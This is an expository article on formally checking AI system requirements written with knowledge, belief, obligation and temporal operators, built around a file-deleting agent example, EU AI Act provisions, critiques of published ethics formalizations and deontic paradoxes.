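# Checking AI system specifications that use modal and epistemic operators with formal methods

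## What modal and epistemic requirements say, and what it takes to check them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computation to establish whether a system meets a requirement. For an AI agent that manages files, one requirement might be that the agent deletes a file only if a backup exists. Another might be that it deletes a file only if it *knows* that a backup exists. An agent that deletes files at random, and happens to pick only files with backups, meets the first requirement but not the second.

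The two requirements also differ in how they are checked. Checking the first at a given moment only requires looking at whether the agent is deleting and whether there is a backup at that moment. Checking the second also requires looking at every situation the agent might be in, given its information, and seeing whether there is a backup in all of them. "Must" and "believes" work the same way. Logicians treat such words as modal operators, because whether a statement using them is true in one situation depends on what holds in others. Those about knowledge are called epistemic operators. Written as formulas, with → for "if … then" and K_agent for "the agent knows that", the two requirements are delete → backup and delete → K_agent backup.

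### Worlds, accessibility and time

The standard way of giving these operators a meaning starts from worlds (or states), each of which is one complete way the system could be at a moment. A Kripke model, which takes its name from the philosopher Saul Kripke, consists of a set of worlds, a valuation that fixes which basic facts hold at each world, and an accessibility relation for each operator and agent, which fixes the worlds that count as possible from a given world. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, build up the truth of a formula from its parts. A basic fact is true where the valuation makes it true, "not" and "and" work as usual, and the modal operators get these clauses:

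- □φ (necessarily φ) is true at w if φ is true at every world accessible from w.
- K_a φ (agent a knows φ) is true at w if φ is true at every world that a cannot tell apart from w.
- B_a φ (agent a believes φ) is true at w if φ is true at every world that a, at w, considers most plausible.

The same clause is used here with three different relations. The relation for □ is not fixed. "Must" could range over everything that is physically possible or everything the operating system permits, so a requirement with a bare □ is incomplete until someone specifies which. For knowledge in software, the relation is usually indistinguishability between global states. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) defines a global state as one local state for each agent and one for the environment. An agent cannot distinguish two global states exactly when its local state is the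 same in both. It knows φ if φ is true in every reachable global state that contains its current local state. This definition does not require the agent to have a mind, and Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires and message buffers.

The formula ¬K_a φ (agent a does not know φ) is weaker than K_a ¬φ (a knows that φ is false). The formula ¬K_a ¬φ means that a considers φ possible. When both ¬K_a φ and ¬K_a ¬φ hold, a is ignorant about φ.

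Requirements on agents usually concern time as well. An execution is an endless sequence of moments, and temporal operators look along it from the present one:

- Gφ means that φ holds now and always from now on. G(delete → K_agent backup) extends the second requirement to every moment of the run.
- Fφ means that φ holds now or at some later time. G(request → F report) demands that every request for a backup eventually leads to a report.
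- Pφ means that φ holds now or held at some earlier time. P backup is true if there has ever been a backup, even one that has since disappeared.

The operators are more useful in combination. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines K_a φ as true at a moment of an execution if φ is true at the same moment of every execution that would have given agent a the same observations so far. This assumes that the agent forgets nothing, which is one of several options. Diagnosis requires that an observer eventually finds out about every fault, written G(fault → F K_a P fault). Opacity requires that an observer never finds out about a secret event, written G ¬K_a P secret.

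The diagnosis formula needs the P because a fault may be over before anyone can infer it. In one of Bollig's examples, an invisible error occurs, followed by one uninformative step and then a signal that appears only after such an error. The observer learns of the error only from the signal, so the system satisfies the diagnosis formula but fails the stricter G(fault → K_a fault), which requires knowledge at the moment of the error. Without the signal, faulty and healthy executions look the same forever, so the system fails the diagnosis formula too. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) covers diagnosis by several observers and diagnosis within a time limit, using formulas built from the same components with little nesting of knowledge operators.

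### The deletion example

Suppose the file agent can consult a report from a backup service before it deletes a file, but cannot inspect the backup store or consult anything else. At first there are three worlds. In w1 there is a backup and the report reads "ok"; in w2 there is a backup but no report has arrived; in w3 there is neither a backup nor a report. A variant adds w4, in which the report reads "ok" but is stale because the backup has since been lost.

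| World | Backup | Report | K_agent backup, without w4 | K_agent backup, with w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | ok | true | false |
| w2 | yes | none | false | false |
| w3 | no | none | false | false |
| w4 | no | ok (stale) | (no such world) | false |

The fourth column follows from the clause for K. The agent has an "ok" report only in w1, so it can tell w1 apart from every other world. A backup exists in w1, so the agent knows there that one exists. It has no report in w2 or w3, so it cannot tell those two worlds apart. Because no backup exists in w3, the agent does not know in either world that a backup exists, although one does exist in w2.

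When w4 is added to the model, w1 and w4 become accessible from each other because the agent's report is the same in both. The backup is missing in w4, so the agent in w1 no longer knows that the backup exists, even though in w1 it is still there and the report still reads "ok". A rule of deleting only on an "ok" report therefore satisfies G(delete → K_agent backup) in the model without w4 but can violate it in the model with w4.

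The knowledge in the small model came from the fact that, in all three worlds, there is a backup if the report reads "ok". By the clause for K, an agent knows everything that is true throughout the model, and Bollig sets the corresponding fact about executions as an exercise. So an engineer who forgets about stale reports has unintentionally credited the agent with knowing that reports are never stale. Even a stale report supports a weaker conclusion. If the service only issues a report after making a backup, an "ok" report lets the agent know P backup, which means that there was a backup at some time.

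If the agent treats fresh reports as more plausible than stale ones, then its most plausible world after an "ok" report is w1. It therefore believes in both w1 and w4 that a backup exists. In w1 this belief is true but is not knowledge, and in w4 it is false.

Adding a second agent allows operators for group knowledge. Here the second agent is the backup service, which sees whether the backup exists but not whether its report has arrived. In w1 of the three-world model, both agents know that there is a backup. However, the service cannot rule out w2, where the file agent does not know this, so the service does not know that the file agent knows. Common knowledge of φ requires φ to hold at every world reachable in any number of steps along the members' accessibility relations. Two steps lead from w1 through w2 to w3, where there is no backup, so the agents do not have common knowledge that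 there is one. Distributed knowledge is what the group would know if its members pooled their information. It requires φ to hold only at worlds that *no* member can rule out. In w1 of the four-world model, neither agent knows that there is both a backup and an "ok" report, since the service cannot rule out w2 and the file agent cannot rule out w4. Together they can rule out both worlds, so they have distributed knowledge of both facts.

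### The laws of knowledge and belief

The general laws, or axioms, that an operator satisfies depend on the properties of its accessibility relation. The table lists the four that matter most. It gives D for belief and the others for knowledge, but each can apply to either operator.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on accessibility | Knowledge (S5) | Belief (KD45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
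| T | K_a φ → φ | Whatever an agent knows is true | Every world is accessible from itself | yes | no |
| D | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ | An agent never believes both a claim and its negation | Some world is accessible from every world | yes, by T | yes |
| 4 | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | An agent knows what it knows | Two steps never lead further than one | yes | yes |
| 5 | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | An agent knows what it does not know | Worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other | yes | yes |

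The two packages are traditionally called S5 and KD45. Both also contain the distribution axiom K, under which an agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. Belief has to do without T because a belief can be false, as in w4, which is not among the worlds that the agent considers most plausible there. The other three laws still hold for belief. World w2 illustrates axiom 5 for knowledge. In both w2 and w3, the agent does not know that there is a backup. These are the only worlds it considers possible in w2, so it knows there that it does not know.

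Philosophers have disputed these laws as accounts of human knowledge, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues call negative introspection, axiom 5, the most debatable of them. The dispute has less force for a software agent, whose knowledge is defined using the relation "has the same local state as". This is an equivalence relation, since every state has the same local state as itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. All the S5 laws follow from this, but the definition of knowledge may not fit what the person who wrote the requirement had in mind.

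A more serious problem is that the distribution axiom, together with the rule that agents know everything true throughout the model, makes agents logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they know. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that anyone who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar would then know the weekday of July 26, 5018. They also note that cryptography depends on real agents not being omniscient, because an intruder who has a large number cannot in practice compute its prime factors. K_a φ therefore means that a's information implies φ, whether or not a could ever work φ out. This has opposite effects on the two main kinds of requirement. A requirement that an agent act only when it knows something becomes easier to satisfy, since the agent can pass the check without having drawn the conclusion. A requirement that an observer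 never know something becomes harder to satisfy, and the check can report a leak that no real observer could exploit.

### Model checking and proof

Model checking is one of two families of methods for finding out whether a requirement holds. It takes a formula and a model, together with a world or an initial state, and returns "yes" or "no"; practical tools usually add a counterexample when the answer is "no". The calculation behind the table of worlds above was a small example. A computer does the same thing systematically, starting with the smallest parts of the formula and labelling every world where each part is true. A world gets the label K_a φ if all the worlds accessible from it already have the label φ. The number of steps grows only with the length of the formula times the size of the model, but van Ditmarsch and colleagues warn that the model itself can be very large, because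 a model with n basic facts may have 2^n worlds.

Proof does not need a model at all. It takes in axioms and rules, along with premises that describe the system, and returns a derivation, a list of formulas in which each is an axiom or a premise or follows from earlier ones by a rule. In the deletion example the premises might be that an "ok" report implies a backup, and that the agent knows when it has an "ok" report. The derivation is short:

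1. ok → backup (premise)
2. ok → K_agent ok (premise)
3. K_agent(ok → backup) (from 1, since the agent knows whatever holds throughout the system)
4. K_agent ok → K_agent backup (from 3, by the distribution axiom)
5. ok → K_agent backup (from 2 and 4)

If the agent deletes only on an "ok" report, delete → K_agent backup follows immediately. Step 3 is valid only because premise 1 holds at every world; we can't infer that the agent knows something just because it is true at the present world. The possibility of stale reports, which made the requirement fail in the model, also makes premise 1 false, so we can no longer use the derivation to conclude anything about the system.

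A derivation covers all of the infinitely many models in which its premises hold, whereas a model check covers only the model it was given. This generality requires more computation. Deciding whether a formula holds in all S5 models with two or more agents is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With common knowledge, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, so any general method needs exponential time in the worst case. When a proof search fails, it may also be unclear whether the formula is invalid or the search was too short. Lomuscio and Penczek report that theorem proving for epistemic logic attracted little attention as a way of verifying concrete systems, partly because of this complexity. Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi argued in the early 1990s that model checking might suit reasoning about knowledge better, but the first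 contribution to this approach that Lomuscio and Penczek know of, by Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov, dates from 1999.

These ideas are older and come from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the formal study of knowledge to G. H. von Wright's work in 1951, and the reading of knowledge as truth in all the worlds compatible with an agent's information to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Kripke's work in the same period supplied the general theory of models with accessibility relations. Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s with different questions. Fagin and colleagues, whose 1995 book became the standard text, ask what a robot needs to know to open a safe, and how it knows whether it knows enough. They and others tied accessibility to the local states of processes in a running system, which lets an engineer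 compute knowledge from a description of a program.

Checking such a requirement starts with writing the formula, which means choosing the operator, the agent and the part of the sentence that the operator governs. The next step is to test the formula by itself, since it may contradict itself or be true of every system. The third is to build the model and decide what each agent observes and remembers. One can then choose a method, which needs care because some standard verification techniques rely on assumptions that modal operators break, and run a model checker or a theorem prover. After the verdict, someone still has to decide what "knows" refers to in an actual program or neural network, and how far a result about the model applies to the running system.

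## Writing the requirement: choosing the operator, the agent and the scope

Writing a requirement as a formula means settling questions that the English sentence leaves open. In "the agent must be sure that a backup exists before it deletes a file", for example, "sure" could mean knowledge or belief, and the company might want a human overseer to be sure as well. "Must" could refer to what the agent is able to do or to what company policy demands. If the formula contains several operators, their order also matters.

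### Knowledge, belief and whose they are

The table below compares four wordings of the rule in three variants of the deletion example.

- Variant A is the three-world model. The agent deletes only at w1, where it has an "ok" report.
- Variant B adds w4, the world with the stale report. The agent deletes on any "ok" report, so at w1 and w4, and considers w1 more plausible than w4.
- Variant C has three worlds again, but a trigger that the agent cannot see causes deletions at w1 and w2. The agent considers w2 and w3 equally plausible.

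In all three variants, the agent's local state contains only the report, so the agent does not register the deletion itself, and the overseer sees nothing. For belief, the table follows Demey's *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models* (2018), where the most plausible worlds come only from those the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. "Yes" means the formula is true at every world of the variant. It is always true at worlds without a deletion, because an "if … then" statement is true when its first part is false.

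| Wording | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete → backup | yes | no | yes |
| delete → K_agent backup | yes | no | no |
| delete → B_agent backup | yes | yes | no |
| delete → K_overseer backup | no | no | no |

In variant A the only deletion is at w1, where the agent knows there is a backup and therefore believes it. The overseer cannot rule out w3, where there is no backup.

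In variant B the agent also deletes at w4, where the backup is gone, so the plain wording fails. Because the report may be stale, the agent believes at w1 and w4 that the backup exists but does not know it, so the knowledge wording fails and the belief wording holds. A system can therefore satisfy a requirement about belief and still destroy the last copy of a file. The overseer still cannot rule out w3, and now cannot rule out w4 either.

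In variant C both deleted files happen to have backups, which satisfies the plain wording. But at w2 the agent neither knows nor believes that there is a backup, since w3 is as plausible as w2. If the modeller made w2 more plausible than w3, the belief entry would change to "yes" without any change in what the system does. The overseer wording fails for the same reason as in variant A. The plain and knowledge wordings give different results only in this variant, because the trigger makes deletion depend on something the agent cannot see.

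Since an agent can only know what is true, delete → K_agent backup implies delete → backup. The belief wording implies neither of these. Demey also discusses safe belief, an operator between knowledge and belief in strength, which requires φ to be true at every indistinguishable world that is at least as plausible as the actual one. In variant B, the agent safely believes at w1 that there is a backup, because w4, where there is none, is less plausible than w1. It does not safely believe this at w4, because φ must also be true at the actual world. A requirement worded with safe belief would therefore have caught the loss at w4 while still accepting the deletion at w1.

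The overseer's row also depends on what the overseer can see. If it could see only whether a deletion was under way, the row would read yes, no, yes. In variant C, it would then know that a backup exists even though the agent deleting the file does not know this, because deletions in that model occur only where there are backups. This is unlikely to be what a company means by human oversight. A requirement that uses "the overseer knows" therefore needs to specify what the overseer observes, and perhaps also that the information must come from the backup service.

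Obligations also belong to someone. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, write O_a φ for "a ought to see to it that φ". They use a separate operator for each agent, on the grounds that the law directs duties at particular agents. They considered adding a second subscript for the party to whom the duty is owed, but left it out because they had no satisfactory rule for combining an agent's duties to different people into what it ought to do overall. A single O without a subscript can express that several agents ought to coordinate, which their operators cannot, but it does not specify who is at fault if they fail to.

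### Four readings of "must"

The sentence "deletions must have backups" can be written □(delete → backup), and its truth depends on what □ means. Suppose company policy forbids deletion without a backup, and the documentation states that the agent deletes only when the report reads "ok" and that a backup exists whenever it does.

| Reading of □ | What □(delete → backup) means | Variant A | Variant B |
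|---|---|---|---|
| At all reachable states | The system never gets into a state with a deletion and no backup | true | false |
| At all conceivable states | A deletion without a backup is impossible even in principle | false | false |
| Obligatory | Wherever everyone follows the policy, deletions have backups | true | true |
| Provable | The sentence follows from the documentation | true | true |

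Verification usually concerns reachable states. The formula G(delete → backup), checked on every execution from the initial state, requires backup to hold in every reachable state where delete holds. Rong and Ding use □ for a related notion they call historical necessity, where □φ means that φ is true however the world develops from the present moment.

If "necessary" means true in every conceivable state, only logical truths are necessary. The facts "delete", "backup" and "ok" have eight combinations, and two of them contain a deletion without a backup, so "every deletion has a backup" is not a necessary truth. This reading becomes useful once someone lists the states to exclude. An engineer who excludes only physically impossible states would keep the stale report in the model, even if nobody has ever seen one.

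An obligation can be in force while someone violates it. At w4 in variant B, the policy still applies and the agent breaks it. Axiom T, by which □φ implies φ, must therefore fail for obligation. Checking O(delete → backup) shows only what the policy requires, so we must also check G(delete → backup) to find out whether the agent complies. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose a deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission) for finding conflicts between what an agent ought to do and what is actually happening. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith instead build obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions into an abstraction of the system and ask ordinary temporal questions about it. Compliance could then be as simple as G ¬(delete ∧ forbidden), but whoever builds the model has to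 label the forbidden cases correctly.

Provability depends on premises, and in variant B the documentation's premise about the report is false. Even with true premises, □ read as "provable" follows different laws from the other readings. By Löb's theorem, a theory strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. So an engineer who uses □ to mean "provable" cannot automatically add axiom T to that theory.

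### The order of operators

Suppose that a log shows that exactly one user has access to a file but not which one. In one world it is Alice and in the other Bob, and the agent cannot tell the worlds apart. With ∃x for "there is some x such that", compare:

- K_agent ∃x access(x): the agent knows that someone has access. This is true.
- ∃x K_agent access(x): there is someone of whom the agent knows that they have access. This is false, because neither Alice nor Bob has access in both worlds.

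If the agent must know *who* can read a file before sharing it, the quantifier has to come before the knowledge operator. For secrecy, ¬∃x K_intruder access(x) requires only that an intruder not know who has access, while ¬K_intruder ∃x access(x) requires that the intruder not even know that anyone does. The engineer must also say what x ranges over, since knowing that account 4711 has access isn't the same as knowing which person that is. Such choices arise in proposals to formalize ethics, for example. *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems* (Hooker, 2024) proposes writing ethical principles in quantified modal logic and using machine learning to determine whether a particular case satisfies them.

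The same problem arises with temporal operators. Suppose that the backup service is certain to make a backup eventually, but has no deadline and sends no report. The agent then knows that there will be a backup, so K_agent F backup is true. But F K_agent backup is false, because the agent never comes to know that a backup exists. At every moment, the backup might still be to come. Conversely, if the agent has no idea whether the service works, and tonight the service makes a backup and reports it, then F K_agent backup is true now but K_agent F backup is false. An engineer who writes delete → K_agent F backup allows the agent to delete a file before a backup exists, as long as the agent knows that there will eventually be one.

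With obligation, O K_agent backup means that the agent ought to know that there is a backup, and K_agent O backup means that the agent knows that there ought to be one. If the policy is part of its instructions, the agent can know at w3 that there ought to be a backup although there is none. If the company adopts a rule that agents must verify backups but forgets to tell the agent, the agent has a duty to know that there is a backup but doesn't know that it has this duty. K_agent O K_agent backup expresses both the duty and the agent's knowledge of it. The next section covers the odd consequences of O K along with the paradoxes.

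Even a single temporal operator can cause errors if its two arguments are easy to swap. Rong and Ding discuss a borrower who must pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. They define U(φ, ψ) to mean that φ holds until ψ does. If p stands for paying interest and q for repayment, the formula should be U(O_a[a]p, q), where [a]p means that a sees to it that p. Their introduction instead gives U(q, O_a[a]p). Some logicians put the end point first, but under Rong and Ding's definition and this reading of p and q, that formula places the duty after the repayment.

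### What the European AI Act would need

Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, written with Christoph Benzmüller, shows how many of these choices a single real text requires. The Act is the European Union's regulation of AI systems, in force since August 2024. Lawniczak read it repeatedly for modal expressions and matched each kind with a logic that might represent it:

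| What the Act contains | Example | Suitable logic |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, prohibitions, permissions | "shall", "shall not", "may" or "is empowered to" | Standard deontic logic |
| Contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when someone violates another obligation | Art. 20: providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system | Dyadic deontic logic, where obligations are conditional |
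| Duties of particular agents | Art. 16: providers must have a quality management system | STIT ("see to it that") logic |
| Beliefs | Art. 20: the provider "considers" that its system does not comply | Epistemic logic |
| Time | Art. 23: importers must verify compliance before placing a system on the market | Temporal logic |
| Exceptions | Art. 5: police may not use real-time biometric identification in public, unless strictly necessary for listed aims | Non-monotonic logic, where new facts can cancel a conclusion |
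| Vagueness | "to the extent to which" | Fuzzy logic, where truth comes in degrees |

Article 20 appears twice because it combines a contrary-to-duty obligation with a belief, and the belief is easy to lose in translation. Compare:

- ¬compliant → O_provider correct
- B_provider ¬compliant → O_provider correct

Under the belief formula, a provider has a duty to act if it wrongly thinks that its system breaks the rules, but not if it hasn't noticed a real breach. The factual formula reverses both results. The Act also covers providers who "have reason to consider" that a system does not comply. That phrase is closer to what a provider's information supports than to what it has concluded, so an ordinary reading of "believes" would be too narrow. Lawniczak calls the difference between belief and fact essential here, but the encoding in the paper's appendix derives the duty from non-compliance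 itself and contains no belief operator.

Other articles involve several parties and times. Under Article 36, if a body that assesses AI systems no longer meets its requirements, the authority that designated it must restrict or withdraw the designation. "No longer" needs a temporal operator because it compares the present with an earlier time. It can also be unclear where to place a negation. Lawniczak first formalizes the case of a compliant system as "the provider must not take corrective action" (O ¬correct), then notes a suggestion that "need not" (¬O correct) may fit better. Only O ¬correct would put a cautious provider in breach for improving a compliant system.

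A formal language for the Act would need all seven kinds of expression and rules for how they interact. Lawniczak's experiments with automated provers cover only part of this. Standard deontic logic was enough for the prohibitions in Article 5, and dyadic deontic logic handled selected contrary-to-duty obligations. Duties of particular agents were harder to formalize. For a logic combining time, duty and agency, the software proved most of the axioms but could not find a model that satisfied them, perhaps because all such models are infinite. One attempt to add agents to dyadic deontic logic yielded models with at most two worlds, and another yielded only one-world models. Lawniczak had not yet tried beliefs, time, exceptions or vagueness.

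Ranking properties by priority is a simpler way to handle exceptions than using a non-monotonic logic. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) write each ethical property without exceptions and then rank the properties. Their program ranks a lie above a truth that endangers someone's life because protection of life has higher priority, but it still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness. This technique would suit competing principles. Article 5 already lists exceptions, so one can put them directly in the formula.

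### A deontic temporal logic for AI ethics

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) combines obligation, time and quantifiers in one language. In its models, each moment has its own accessibility relation for obligation. Oφ is true at a world if φ is true at all worlds accessible from it at that moment. Every world has at least one accessible world at each moment, so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. G and F range over times within a single world. The formulas below write permission as Perm instead of the paper's P, which already stands for the past here. Perm φ is the dual of Oφ and means ¬O¬φ.

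Some of their formulas are axioms about AI systems in general. According to these axioms, an ethical system is always fair (ethical → G fair), a system that is not fair is biased, and a biased system is not ethical. From the last two they derive F ¬fair → F ¬ethical, which means that a system that is unfair at some point is also unethical at some point. The derivation uses only the axioms, so it does not test any particular system.

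The tests used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can be true together, to check five formulas for each of two systems against public datasets. One system is COMPAS, which estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and the other approves loans. Each formula applies to every individual in the data, or to every pair if it compares two individuals.

| System | Formula | Priya and Rao's intended meaning | Result |
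|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | G Perm(priors → assessed) | It may assess people with prior offences | satisfied |
| COMPAS | O(¬sensitive → assessed) | It must assess people without using sensitive attributes | not satisfied |
| COMPAS | ¬Perm(sensitive → labelled) | It must not label people as reoffenders because of sensitive attributes | not satisfied |
| COMPAS | ¬Perm(¬priors → labelled) | It must not label people without prior offences | not satisfied |
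| COMPAS | G(labelled → F Perm appeal) | People it labels may eventually appeal | satisfied |
| Loans | G(applies → O(approved ∨ ¬approved)) | It must decide every application | satisfied |
| Loans | G((credit ∨ income) → approved) | It approves people who meet the financial criteria | satisfied |
| Loans | O(similar → same outcome) | It must treat similar applicants alike | not satisfied |
| Loans | ¬Perm(sensitive → approved) | It must not base decisions on sensitive attributes | not satisfied |
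| Loans | G(¬approved → F Perm appeal) | Rejected applicants may eventually appeal | satisfied |

Several of these formulas do not have their intended meaning. ¬Perm(sensitive → approved) is equivalent, by the definition of permission, to O ¬(sensitive → approved). An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the formula is equivalent to O(sensitive ∧ ¬approved). In the loan data, "sensitive" is true exactly when the applicant is a woman, so the formula literally requires every applicant to be a woman whose application is rejected. The COMPAS formulas with ¬Perm have the same problem. The formula approved ∨ ¬approved is true of any system, including one that never decides anything.

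A rule that forbids doing one thing without another should apply the prohibition to a conjunction. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that infers people's mental health from their finances. Its consent rule amounts to ¬Perm((collect ∨ use) ∧ ¬consent), though the paper uses F for "forbidden", which a reader could mistake for "eventually". Another of its formulas, O(withdraw → G ¬consent), where G covers all later moments, makes consent invalid forever after a withdrawal, so a participant who changes their mind can never rejoin the study. Making consent invalid only until the participant consents again would avoid that.

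Using a conjunction would not fix the discrimination formulas, however, because ¬Perm(sensitive ∧ approved) would forbid approving women. To express "based on", a formula must compare the decision about a person with the decision the system would have made if only their gender had been different. Priya and Rao include this comparison in their definition of counterfactual fairness, but not in the formulas they tested on the two systems.

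The check also left out parts of the logic. In the published algorithms, Perm and Obl are functions that take a condition's truth value and a time, and return "true" or "false". Any two conditions that are true at a given time therefore have the same status, and no other world is considered. The proof that Priya and Rao display for the second COMPAS formula omits the obligation operator. In the formulas, "assessed" stands for a field that records whether the person reoffended, and "appeal" is true of people with a high risk score or a rejected application, so the two "satisfied" results about appeals are not evidence that anyone could appeal. Priya and Rao present the results as illustrations rather than claims about deployed systems, and say that they checked recorded decisions, not the inner workings of the models that made them.

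## Testing the requirement for contradiction, triviality and paradox

Priya and Rao's formulas included one that is true of every system and one that requires a lender to reject every applicant. An engineer can find faults like these by examining the formula alone, without any data and before anyone builds a model.

### Tests on the formula alone

A formula is satisfiable if it is true in some world of some model. Suppose a company wants its overseer to know about deletions that the agent has hidden from it, and an engineer writes hidden → K_overseer(delete ∧ ¬K_overseer delete). The part after the arrow cannot be true. It implies that the overseer knows there is a deletion and also knows that it does not know this. Since whatever the overseer knows is true (axiom T), it would both know and not know that there is a deletion. The whole formula is still satisfiable, because it is true of a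 system that never hides anything. A satisfiability test on an "if … then" requirement should therefore add the condition as a separate premise. Here the formula and "hidden" cannot both be true in the same world, so the engineer needs a different formula, such as G(delete → F K_overseer P delete).

The result also depends on the accessibility relation. The conflicting obligations O backup ∧ O ¬backup are satisfiable at a world from which no world is accessible, because every formula is vacuously true at all accessible worlds and so everything is obligatory there. Axiom D rules such worlds out. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) gives the corresponding example for necessity: "if p is necessary, then p is possible" holds if every world has an accessible world, but not in all Kripke models.

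If a formula's negation is unsatisfiable, the formula is valid and therefore useless as a requirement. Knowledge operators make validity hard to spot. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues contrast K_a(p ∨ ¬p), which is valid, with K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p, which means that a knows whether p is true. At w2 of the three-world model, K_agent(backup ∨ ¬backup) is true, although the agent does not know whether there is a backup. An engineer who wants an agent to recognize its own ignorance might write ¬K_agent backup → K_agent ¬K_agent backup. This is axiom 5, so it holds in every system whose knowledge is defined by local states, including a thermostat.

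A formula that is neither contradictory nor valid can still hold trivially in a particular model, which verification engineers call vacuity. For example, G(delete → K_agent backup) holds if the agent never deletes anything. The usual test replaces part of the formula with something stronger and checks again. Replacing K_agent backup with "false" gives G ¬delete, and if that also holds, the original formula holds regardless of what the agent knows. Similarly, the secrecy requirement G ¬K_a P secret holds whenever the secret event never occurs, because nobody can know that something happened if it did not. The engineer can write G ¬delete and G ¬secret at the same time as the requirements and require both to fail when model checked.

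Knowledge operators need one more vacuity test, which keeps the agent's behaviour the same but computes its knowledge as if it observed nothing. If K_agent backup is still true when the agent deletes, then a backup exists in every reachable state, and the agent's observations don't affect the result.

It also helps to check whether the formula classifies very small models as its author would. In one execution, the agent deletes a file while it knows there is a backup. A moment later the backup service, which mirrors the file store, removes the backup as well. This execution satisfies G(delete → K_agent backup), but the file is gone. An author who meant that the file should remain recoverable has to add something like G(delete → G backup), and decide whether the agent must know this too.

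A countermodel with two or three worlds is often enough to expose a difference of this kind. In Andrieu and Sileo's core set of 160 pairs of modal problems, every invalid inference has a countermodel of that size. However, they generated the formulas from compact schemas, so a long legal requirement may need more worlds.

### Consequences nobody wants

A requirement can pass these tests and still imply something absurd. Standard deontic logic combines the distribution axiom with axiom D and the rule that every logical truth is obligatory. In this logic, O(backup) implies O(backup ∨ delete), because "backup" implies "backup or delete". Alf Ross described this pattern in 1941, using the example of a duty to post a letter, which implies a duty to post it or burn it. In ordinary English, a duty to do one thing or another leaves a choice, but the formula only means that at least one of them happens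 in every acceptable world. The difference matters if a compliance report counts derived duties, because an agent that deletes the only copy of a file would then be recorded as fulfilling the duty to back it up or delete it.

Duties to know things cause worse trouble. Suppose the policy is that the overseer ought to know about any breach, written breach → O K_overseer breach, and that there has been a breach. Then:

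1. O K_overseer breach (from the policy and the fact)
2. K_overseer breach → breach (axiom T)
3. O(K_overseer breach → breach) (from 2, since logical truths are obligatory)
4. O breach (from 1 and 3, by distribution)

So the breach ought to occur. Lennart Åqvist described this paradox in 1967. The policy surely also contains O ¬breach, so the requirements contradict each other by axiom D. A duty to know *whether* there is a breach, O(K_overseer breach ∨ K_overseer ¬breach), avoids the problem because in the acceptable worlds the overseer knows that there is no breach. The specification can also omit O and use G(breach → F K_overseer P breach).

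### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm published the best-known paradox of deontic logic in 1963. Adapted to the file agent, his four sentences are:

- The agent ought not to delete the file.
- It ought to be that if the agent does not delete the file, it does not send a deletion notice.
- If the agent deletes the file, it ought to send a notice.
- The agent deletes the file.

Intuitively the sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. With d for deletion and n for the notice, the most literal translation is O ¬d, O(¬d → ¬n), d → O n and d. It leads to a contradiction:

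1. O ¬d → O ¬n (from O(¬d → ¬n), by distribution)
2. O ¬n (from 1 and O ¬d)
3. O n (from d → O n and d)
4. ¬O ¬n (from 3, by axiom D)

Moving the O in the two conditional sentences removes the contradiction but makes at least one sentence redundant:

| If it does not delete | If it deletes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬n) | d → O n | Contradiction |
| ¬d → O ¬n | d → O n | The left formula follows from d |
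| O(¬d → ¬n) | O(d → n) | The right formula follows from O ¬d |
| ¬d → O ¬n | O(d → n) | Both formulas follow from the other two sentences |

The combination O(¬d → ¬n) with O(d → n) is the most dangerous in practice. It is consistent, so a satisfiability test does not flag it, but it still implies O ¬n, which means that an agent that has deleted the file ought not to report the deletion.

The contradiction in the literal translation comes from deriving duties both from facts (factual detachment) and from other duties (deontic detachment). *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which encodes norms for a rule-based solver, writes these rules as p ∧ (p → O q) → O q and O p ∧ (p → O q) → O q. The first formula is valid because it only applies an "if … then" statement, but the second is not valid in standard deontic logic, since p → O q is true whenever p is false, whether or not q is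 a duty.

Rules about what to do after a breach are common, and Article 20 of the AI Act contains one. *PolicyKG* (2026), a system that uses language models to formalize institutional policies, adopts the axioms of standard deontic logic. It translates "Students must register before classes begin" as ∀x(Student(x) → O RegisterBefore(x, Classes)). This works for a simple duty, but if the policy also said what late students must do, the translator would have to choose where to put the O, as in Chisholm's paradox.

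Dyadic deontic logic makes the condition part of the operator. O(φ/ψ) means "given ψ, it ought to be that φ", and is true if φ holds in all the best worlds among those where ψ holds. The four sentences become O ¬d (given anything), O(¬n/¬d), O(n/d) and d. One ranking of worlds that makes them all true puts "no deletion, no notice" first, "deletion with notice" second and the other two combinations last. For each of the three duties, another ranking makes it false and the other two true, so none is redundant.

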